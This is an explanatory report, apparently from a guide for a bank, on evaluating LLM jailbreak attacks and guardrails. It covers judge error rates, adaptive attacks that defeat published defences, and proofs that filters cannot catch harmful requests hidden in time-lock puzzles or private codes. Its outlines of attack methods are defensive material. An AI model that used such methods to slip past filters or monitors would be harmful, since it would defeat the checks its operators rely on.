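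Conley and Chang conclude that performance on single prompts does not predict performance in conversation, but the results for the Nova models suggest that other differences between the two tests also affected the rates. An attacker who can send several messages can always open with the single prompt, so allowing more messages can't by itself make a model harder to break. The 35-point drop for Nova Lite must come from another difference, such as the goals, the prompts or how the tests count attempts. The same differences could account for part of the rise in the other models' rates.

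The multi-turn rates are also less precise than they look, because the roughly 466 attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation probably succeed or fail together. GPT-5.4's rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the attacks were independent, but nearly 9 if each conversation counted as one observation.

### Prompts and attempts

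The Cisco team that compiled the prompts deliberately included many with high success rates. Conley and Chang warn that the resulting rates describe this collection and don't estimate how often such failures happen in the world. The rates also depend heavily on the mix of topics. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time when the topic was bomb threats and 61.3 per cent when it was murder. A benchmark with nine bomb-threat attacks for every murder attack would give these models an average ASR of 9 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if the proportions were reversed.

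The number of attempts matters just as much. In announcing the R1 results, Cisco did not say how many prompts the algorithm could try for each request. Its 36 per cent ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore hard to compare with the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose ASR against a model of that name depended heavily on the number of attempts.

A low attack success rate may not mean that a model is safe, either. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 models and found that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions. Conley and Chang cite research by Ren and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, in which scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A buyer comparing a small model with a large one may therefore be measuring mostly their capability.

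### Errors by the judge

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judge matters. They applied 11 attack methods to 60 harmful questions and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini. After discarding obvious refusals, they labeled 330 replies by hand. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if it addressed the question's harmful intent and answered the question completely. The published error rates imply that 73 replies met both conditions.

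The researchers then ran eight published judging methods on the same replies, along with their own. Most of the methods are named after the attack or benchmark they came from. In the table, the first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published rates. (The figures for DAN and StrongREJECT appear to cover slightly fewer than 330 replies.)

| Judge | Replies flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
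|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I-FSJ | 0% | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DAN | about 7% | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | about 9% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% | 3% |
| HarmBench, prompted model | 34% | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 35% | 75.2% | 46.1% | 72.6% | 24% |
| ADC (HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier) | 35% | 80.3% | 53.5% | 84.9% | 21% |
| PastTense | 42% | 69.4% | 39.9% | 75.3% | 32% |
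| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 91% |
| JailMeter (the researchers' own) | 22% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 2% |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge flags. Different judges flagged between 0 and 92 per cent of these replies as jailbreaks, while humans flagged 22 per cent.

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge. I-FSJ's judging method flagged none of the 330 replies as jailbreaks, yet it was 77.9 per cent accurate because the jailbreak had failed in 257 of them. CodeAttack's judge found nearly three-quarters of the jailbreaks but had lower accuracy.

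The false positive rate matters more, and it can be calculated from the other figures. HarmBench's prompted judge had a recall of 80.8 per cent, so it caught 59 of the 73 jailbreaks. Those 59 made up 52.7 per cent of its flags, so it flagged 112 replies, 53 of them wrongly. Dividing 53 by the 257 failed attacks gives a false positive rate of 20.6 per cent.

If the true ASR is t, the judge's recall is r and its false positive rate is f, the expected reported ASR is

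R = t × r + (1 − t) × f

With a true ASR of 5 per cent, this judge would report

0.05 × 0.808 + 0.95 × 0.206 = 23.6 per cent

A model that never failed would still have a reported attack success rate (ASR) of about 21 per cent. If a developer cut the true ASR from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the reported figure would fall only from 23.6 to 22.1 per cent, and a test with a few hundred prompts would probably not detect the improvement.

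Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

t = (R − f) / (r − f)

Here that is (23.6 − 20.6) / (80.8 − 20.6), which gives the original 5 per cent. The correction works only if r and f hold for the replies being tested. If this judge reported 18 per cent on another test, the formula would give a true ASR of about −4 per cent. A negative result usually means the error rates came from a different kind of reply.

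The example above also borrows r and f, because Huang and colleagues removed the refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. If a full test has 1,000 attempts, the model might plainly refuse 700, and 50 of the other 300 might be real jailbreaks. A judge that never mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak will then flag about 40 real jailbreaks and 52 failed attempts. The reported ASR is about 9 per cent, which is much closer to the true 5 per cent but still nearly double it. A tester can estimate r and f by having people label a random sample of the test's own replies, or skip the correction and check every flagged reply by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did.

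JailMeter's own score deserves some caution because its developers labeled the test data using the same definition of success that they built into the judge. Other judges were designed for different definitions; CodeAttack's judge, for instance, scores whether a reply violates OpenAI's usage policy. Some of the errors in the table therefore result from differing definitions of a jailbreak.

The stricter definition does exclude some false successes, though. When Huang and colleagues rescored the 11 attack methods, several succeeded much less often than originally reported. Success rates fell most for methods that reword or break up the request, because the new wording can drift away from the original goal. The model then answers a harmless question, and a lenient judge counts this as a success.

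The bank can avoid much of this trouble because its definition of failure is simple. It can put a made-up customer with a balance of £7,318.42 in a test copy of the assistant, then use ordinary code to search each reply for that number. The search would miss a balance the model rounded or wrote in words, but it would almost never raise a false alarm.

### Testing a guardrail

Like a regression set, a guardrail benchmark needs harmless prompts as well as attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on four collections of attacks and four of harmless prompts. The harmless collections included maths problems, programming tasks and OR-Bench, which measures how often a system blocks requests it should allow.

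Zhang and colleagues also report separately how many attacks got past the guardrail and how many got past both the guardrail and the model. If a guardrail lets through 20 per cent of attacks and the model resists 70 per cent of those, the combined ASR is 6 per cent. A vendor could quote the 6 per cent as if the guardrail alone had achieved it. A buyer should also ask for the percentage of attacks that got past the guardrail, or for the model's ASR with the guardrail off.

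*SoK* (2025), a survey that tested many guardrails on the same attacks, found a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, had the lowest average attack success rate when checking prompts, 13.5 per cent, but its false positive rate was comparatively high. Most guardrails added no more than about half a second of delay.

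*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate guardrail. One agent compares each incoming prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. A second agent compares the target model's reply with about 900 replies to earlier jailbreaks. The test used more than 1,400 attack prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The detection rates below are for attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an old model that the researchers chose for its weak safety training.

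| Guardrail | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard (input only) | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

The reference material for Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent overlapped with the test. It included stored prompts from GCG and PAIR and summaries of the papers that introduced GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, and all four attacks appear in the test. GuardrailAgent caught every AutoDAN prompt, which the researchers attribute to these prompts having nearly the same content. PAIR prompts vary more, and it caught between 70 and 77 per cent of them, depending on the target model.

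The headline rate also includes attacks that would have failed anyway. When Chang and colleagues counted only prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent's detection rate fell to 88.5 per cent and Llama Guard 4's to 64.8 per cent. GuardrailAgent still led, but these lower figures are more relevant to a buyer.

The extra detection would add more than ten seconds to a bank customer's wait for each answer. GuardrailAgent took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 seconds to check a reply, mostly because it waits for calls to another company's model. The reported cost of both checks is about $0.009 per request, so a bank with a million requests a month would pay about $9,000. Comparing delays across papers can be misleading because, as Islam and colleagues point out, published guardrail speeds come from different hardware, batch sizes and settings.

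### Conversations and actions

A guardrail that judges each message separately can miss an attack that builds up gradually. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, tested a guardrail that keeps a running total of risk over a conversation. It estimates the risk at each turn, converts this to a logit, and updates the total:

G = max(0, previous G + logit − κ)

Here κ is the average logit in harmless conversations, and the guardrail raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Suppose κ is −3 and the threshold is 4. Three turns with estimated risks of 12, 18 and 27 per cent have logits of about −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, so the total rises to 1.0, then 2.5, then 4.5. The third turn triggers an alarm even though no single turn looked more likely than not to be an attack. (When the total is near the threshold, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue.)

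On three collections of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream had false positive rates of 6.6 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 11.5 to 23.8 per cent for five guardrails that assess each turn separately. SafeDream also flagged attacks an average of 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the model complied, while the other five, on average, flagged them after it had complied.

Yan and colleagues, who designed SafeDream, trained and tested it on different parts of the same collections, so the test data resembled the training data unusually closely. A rival method that alters the model's weights had fewer false alarms than SafeDream, at 4.2 to 5.9 per cent. SafeDream also reads the activations of an open-weight model, so a bank that rents its model would face the same obstacle as with Anthropic's probes.

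*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails without proposing a new one. The guardrails protected language models that controlled a simulated household robot, and the test used 300 dangerous instructions and 300 safe ones. No guardrail was best on detection, false alarms and speed together.

The ranking depended on the attack. Against an automated search called RoboPAIR, Llama Guard 3 Vision let through 15 per cent of instructions and EMBGuard let through 65 per cent. Against a template that adds a fixed instruction to the end of the prompt, Llama Guard 3 Vision let through 24 per cent and EMBGuard only 8 per cent. A benchmark with just one of these attacks would have picked a clear winner, and the other attack would have picked the opposite one. (These figures are for versions that checked the text of the instruction without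 the robot's camera image.)

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the harm occurred in the simulator. RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against safety rules, did not intervene in 82 per cent of the dangerous episodes. However, the harm occurred in only 24 per cent of all dangerous episodes, compared with 48 per cent without a guardrail. Llama Guard 3 Vision failed to intervene about half as often as RoboGuard, but the harm still occurred in 20 per cent of episodes. Similarly, a bank testing its refund function should count refunds paid as well as prompts flagged.

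### From benchmark scores to the bank's traffic

Roughly 60 per cent of the prompts in the GuardrailAgent test were attacks. At the bank the share is 0.1 per cent, and this changes what a flag means. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of requests that are attacks, the share of flags that concern a real attack is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a vendor improves the bank's guardrail so that it detects 95 per cent of attacks instead of 90, while the false positive rate stays at 1 per cent. It now flags 950 attacks a month, along with the same 9,990 harmless requests. The share of flags that are real attacks rises only from about 8 per cent to about 9 per cent (950 / 10,940), so the improvement barely changes the work of the person reading the alerts.

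The next table applies the rates Chang and colleagues measured to a month of the bank's traffic.

| | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks flagged | 939 | 720 |
| Attacks missed | 61 | 280 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 15,984 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are real attacks | 5.5% | 42% |

GuardrailAgent had a weighted F1 score of 96 per cent on the benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for Llama Guard 4. At the bank, it would catch 219 more attacks than Llama Guard 4 but also block 14,985 more harmless requests, or about 68 for every extra attack caught. That could be worth it if each attack emptied an account, but most banks would probably prefer Llama Guard 4 if their payment code already caps refunds and checks who is logged in.

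Even this comparison relies on very few false alarms. Llama Guard 4's rate of 0.1 per cent means that it flagged one of 1,000 harmless prompts. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent, or from 25 to 5,600 false alarms a month at the bank. To be reasonably confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A company that handles a million requests a month should be able to collect them easily.

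### Harmless requests that get blocked

The content of those harmless prompts matters even more than their number. Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT write theirs, which include a request to explain renewable energy. Yan and colleagues matched the topics of their harmless conversations to those of the attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed by reacting to the topic alone. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the false positive rates, which were about 1 per cent in the first study and 7 to 24 per cent for the external guardrails in the second. The bank can't learn from either set how often it would block its own customers.

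GuardrailAgent's mistakes show how easily over-blocking happens. It flagged a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because the request resembled an entry in a public collection of jailbreaks. That entry was just a long request for a travel itinerary and should not have been in the collection.

An average can also hide which customers are affected. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's harmless requests come from people reporting fraud or a stolen login. These requests contain words like "hacked", "password" and "someone else's account", and the guardrail blocks 20 per cent of them. If it blocks 0.6 per cent of all other harmless requests, the overall false positive rate is still about 1 per cent, but two-fifths of the false positives are reports of fraud or stolen logins. The bank would find this out only by testing those requests separately.

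### Rerunning the same list

Fixed prompts are most useful for regression testing, because the bank can compare results prompt by prompt. Suppose 40 of 400 saved attacks succeed against the assistant, and 52 succeed after the supplier updates the model. Because the prompts are the same, the bank can count the ones whose result changed. If 20 attacks started working and 8 stopped, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. With two separate samples of 400 prompts, a difference at least as large as that between 40 and 52 would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Reusing the prompts also shows the bank which 20 attacks to investigate. Attacks that work only some of the time still need repeated runs.

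Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the attack success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points in any of a model's weakest areas. They chose 3 points because that exceeds the largest margin of error in their single-prompt test. But that margin applies to the full set of 2,006 prompts, and each area contains only some of them, so the rule could raise many false alarms. Counting the prompts whose results changed would work better.

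Some developers seem to skip even basic regression tests. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A regression test using that one prompt could have caught this in minutes.

A public list loses value as people build defences around it. Developers can train on the prompts, and a guardrail like GuardrailAgent can store them and look for matches, so a high score may show only that the system already had the prompts. The bank should keep some of its attacks private and replace them periodically. Even a private list can't adapt to the guardrail it is testing. A real attacker can reword a blocked message and try again, while the benchmark records a successful block and moves on to the next prompt.

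## Experiments with attackers who adapt, and the theory of filtering

A vendor has to release its guardrail before anyone tries to get past it, so attackers can always adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences by choosing and tuning an attack for each one. Attack success rates (ASRs) exceeded 90 per cent for most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates close to zero.

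Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. Nine of the 14 researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the defences they broke include Google's Model Armor.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

All the attacks used the usual search loop, in which the best attempts so far guide the next ones. The researchers ran it in four ways:

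1. Gradient search used GCG, which needs the model's weights. They tried it on only one defence.
2. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model with no safety training received the methods section of the defence's paper. It made five attempts per session, with a score after each, and had 32 sessions per target.
3. In evolutionary search, one language model rewrote the most promising attacks and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
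4. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The team picked the attack that looked most likely to work against each defence, and the benchmarks differed too, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. The team also checked the successes by hand, because an attacker model can learn to get high automatic scores without exposing any real weakness, as happened with one defence.

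The table covers the eight defences that don't rely on an ordinary guardrail classifier.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | About 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
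| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | Search | 95% |

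MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on a benchmark of fixed attacks. The search raised this to 96 per cent on the same benchmark, so the model had learned to resist very little beyond the fixed attacks.

### Four detectors

The other four defences are the kind of detectors a bank might buy or download. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. They used 80 scenarios and left out the benchmark's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic.

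The table shows results for two of the four models tested. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished.

| Model and detector | Tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no detector | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| with Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
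| with Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| with PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no detector | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| with PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| with Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| with Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| with PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

A vendor that tested its detector with GPT-5 Mini and the fixed attack could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero, but the rate would have been zero without the detector too. The search broke the model in three-quarters of the scenarios.

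Compared with the same model unprotected, PIGuard, the best detector in this test, cut the search's ASR by 29 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini, it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini without a detector lowered the ASR by nearly as much, 25 points, and barely affected the ordinary tasks.

Small differences in the table mean little because the margin of error with 80 scenarios is about 10 points. Protect AI's apparent harm to GPT-5 Mini is probably noise, and its rates also leave out some scenarios.

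Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The results of the fixed attack support this for PIGuard and partly for Protect AI, but PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even that attack on Gemini.

### How closely the tests resemble an attack on the bank

The search had advantages that the bank's customers lack. Each attempt returned the detector's confidence score and whether the detector had flagged the message. The search could also rerun the same scenario hundreds of times without having its account closed.

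Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the 800-query budget, and a patient customer could send that many messages over a weekend. Half of the successful searches against Gemini with a detector needed no more than 21 to 46 queries, depending on the detector.

The score probably matters more, because an attacker running a search can use it to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The bank's customers see only a reply or a refusal. But some detectors are free to download, and anyone can open an account with a cloud provider, so an outsider could get scores from the same product. The outsider still wouldn't know the bank's threshold or system prompt.

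Against MELON with Llama 3.3 as the target, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time even without information about the defence, and full knowledge of it raised the rate to 95 per cent.

The people in the contest are a better match for the bank's attackers, because they didn't know which defences were in place, or whether there were any. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which a bank would not show a customer.

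The bank can also do things that the experiment left out. If it locked an account after five flagged messages, an attacker who needed 46 flagged attempts would use up ten accounts, each with its own identity check. This obstacle comes from the bank's account rules as much as from the detector.

Nasr and colleagues skipped a family of defences that make the agent plan its tool calls before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most scenarios. If the bank's assistant chose the account and the payment from the customer's request alone, an instruction hidden in her receipt couldn't add another refund. The method suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which include many refunds.

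### People against software

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69 per cent). The contestants succeeded in all 29, if a scenario counts as broken when at least one person broke it.

This compares a crowd with a single run of the software. If every run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success, three runs per scenario would raise the success rate to about 97 per cent. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but the researchers also expect extra runs to help a lot.

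Individual contestants' results were much closer to the search's. The best contestant who attempted all 29 scenarios broke 75 per cent of them, about two more than the search. The other two who attempted them all did worse than the search. A bank that can afford only one tester can't assume that a person will beat the software, though the two may well find different weaknesses.

The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a guardrail. In one challenge, contestants attacked six model configurations with and without the PromptGuard detector. For five of the six, the success rate was higher with the detector on, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. It is more likely that different people entered the two versions, or that the same people had more practice by the time they tried the second, than that blocking text made attacks easier.

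### Adding more layers

Vendors often answer results like these by recommending several layers of defence. Suppose the bank has an input check, a model with safety training and an output check, and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Of the bank's 1,000 monthly attacks, one would get through.

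Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks are of a kind that all three layers miss. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so it must miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or about 50 attacks a month. The layers have the same individual scores as before, but the combination is 50 times worse. If all three missed exactly the same attacks, 100 would get through and two of the layers would be useless.

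Layers that resemble each other are unlikely to miss attacks independently. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are fine-tuned versions of the same type of small language model, trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. An attacker who adapts also makes the misses overlap by searching for messages that pass every check. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. In *STACK* (AAAI 2026), a test of a layered pipeline, an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for a standard attack.

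The bank can measure the overlap by sending the same 1,000 attacks to each layer separately. If each of two layers misses 100 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same attacks. If both miss 60 of the same attacks, the second layer adds much less protection than its own score suggests. The test should include attacks found by a new search as well as saved ones.

False alarms also add up, so three layers that each flag 1 per cent of harmless requests together flag up to 3 per cent, or almost 30,000 of the bank's requests a month. A different kind of layer, such as the refund cap in the payment code, is usually more useful than another classifier.

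### What theory rules out

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some language models can't be protected by a filter much weaker than the model. Their main theorem shows that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model for which harmful prompts can be written so that no filter running much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

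The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with two other numbers, r and t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without knowing p and q, a solver has to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times. Extra computers don't help, since each step needs the result of the previous one. The maker can take a shortcut by first replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

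For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the solver could need hours to get a result the maker finds in a moment.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request. A filter that runs faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

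The theorem rests on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The filter must have much less computing time than the model, which is true of most guardrails because a filter as expensive as the model would roughly double the cost. And the model must solve hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem tells a buyer only that such a model exists, not that any commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which attackers used a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

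They also prove stronger results for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. No filter that runs in a practical amount of time can then detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Such a model is in effect sabotaged, so the bank has little reason to fear getting one from an established developer, but somewhat more if it downloads weights from a stranger.

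Ball and colleagues show that an output filter can also fail, even with more computing time than the model, if the harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Disclosure of another customer's balance is easy to recognise, at least if the reply states it in plain words.

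In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a user and a model that have agreed on a private code in which "Your branch opens at nine" means "Mr Shah has £310". A filter that reads only the reply can't detect this. If the model can follow any code and the user might know any code, every sentence could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that must never let a forbidden meaning through would then have to block everything.

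That is a very demanding standard. A filter that reads the whole conversation may notice the code being set up, and a bank can tolerate a small rate of misses. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a user can give the instructions as a computer program. They cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will do something forbidden. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but point to virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard too.

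Their third argument applies to any filter that judges messages one at a time. A user can collect several harmless answers in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. The bank faces a simple version of this. Four £50 refunds on the same £200 purchase would each pass a £50 limit, so the payment code has to cap the total as well.

Under both papers' results, a filter could still stop most attacks on most models, but it can't be guaranteed to stop them all. Ball and colleagues also conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, even with unlimited queries to it. A security vendor has only this outside access when its customer rents a model. The theorems don't cover probes on the model's activations, but this doesn't show that probes are secure.

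Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as access controls and monitoring of users. They also describe a much stricter option, limiting the model to answers from an approved list. For the bank, access control on the lookup function handles the most important case, because an attacker cannot use a code or puzzle to extract a balance that the model never receives.

### Raising the cost of an attack

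A guardrail can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too difficult for most people, or if it blocks universal jailbreaks so that attackers have to start again with each request. Government testers have measured how long such attacks take.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second model required a new jailbreak and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

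The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. AISI also found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests unrelated to biology, and that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Developers put their strongest defences where they fear a catastrophe, so a bank can't infer much from biology results about how well a model resists attacks involving refunds.

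A company that deploys a language model cannot rely on buying a more capable one to resist attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

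More recent results are similar. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express in May 2026, reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. In February, AISI had announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so attacks may come to take fewer expert hours.

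OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. AISI had extensive inside information that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

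### What it means to find nothing

FAR.AI tested the same model and found no universal jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker would spend to find one. The organisation's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes running 1,000 random combinations of published techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts against each of four models.

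| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder. FAR.AI attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, so layers evidently can help when a developer builds them together and keeps testing them.

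The zero results depend on the search method as well as the models. FAR.AI used known techniques and deliberately held some back, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and study the system from inside. Even for random combinations of known techniques, finding none that work in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3 per cent.

Errors by the judge may also have hidden some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares its judge's verdicts with human labels. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 successful attacks (24.7 per cent) and wrongly counted 4 of 87 failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on more than 99 per cent of requests to reach a measured score of 75 per cent. The judge found 249 universal jailbreaks, so the errors can't be that even, but the true number of universal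 jailbreaks was probably higher.

The human-labeled samples for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks, so they can't show how many successes the judge would miss on a strongly defended model, where a single miss matters most.

### Public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for several large developers, has run public jailbreaking contests since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes the results in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In the first contest, contestants broke some open-weight models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants could usually break them within about a day.

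Fredrikson says that models have become substantially more robust since then. The contests have also become harder to enter, because attacking an agent takes more technical work than tricking a chatbot, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The dollar cost of an attack doesn't reflect this difficulty. Attackers can still overcome it, since the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

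Contests also show that attackers can break every model tested even when few of their attempts succeed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 of them, about one in 29, produced harmful results, and every model failed at least once. The figures probably come from a contest AISI ran with Gray Swan.

Gray Swan's latest contest offers $300,000 for prompt injections hidden in material that agents read, with new scenarios scheduled weekly until 2 November 2026. It will be more relevant to the bank than contests about weapons advice. However, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring it, and the bank's own application won't be among the targets.

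### When a higher cost protects the bank

The industry is starting to grade jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: the capability it adds beyond existing tools (which counts most), the range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The draft concerns cyberattacks, and a trick that reveals one bank balance would probably score close to zero on it, even if the leak was serious for the bank.

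The bank needs to compare the attacker's costs with its own losses. Suppose an expert whose time is worth £100 an hour spends seven hours finding a way to get false £50 refunds. The attack costs £700 to develop, so the attacker needs 14 refunds to break even. If the bank notices the pattern and stops it after five, the attacker loses £450. If the guardrail had taken only ten minutes to beat, the first refund would have covered the cost.

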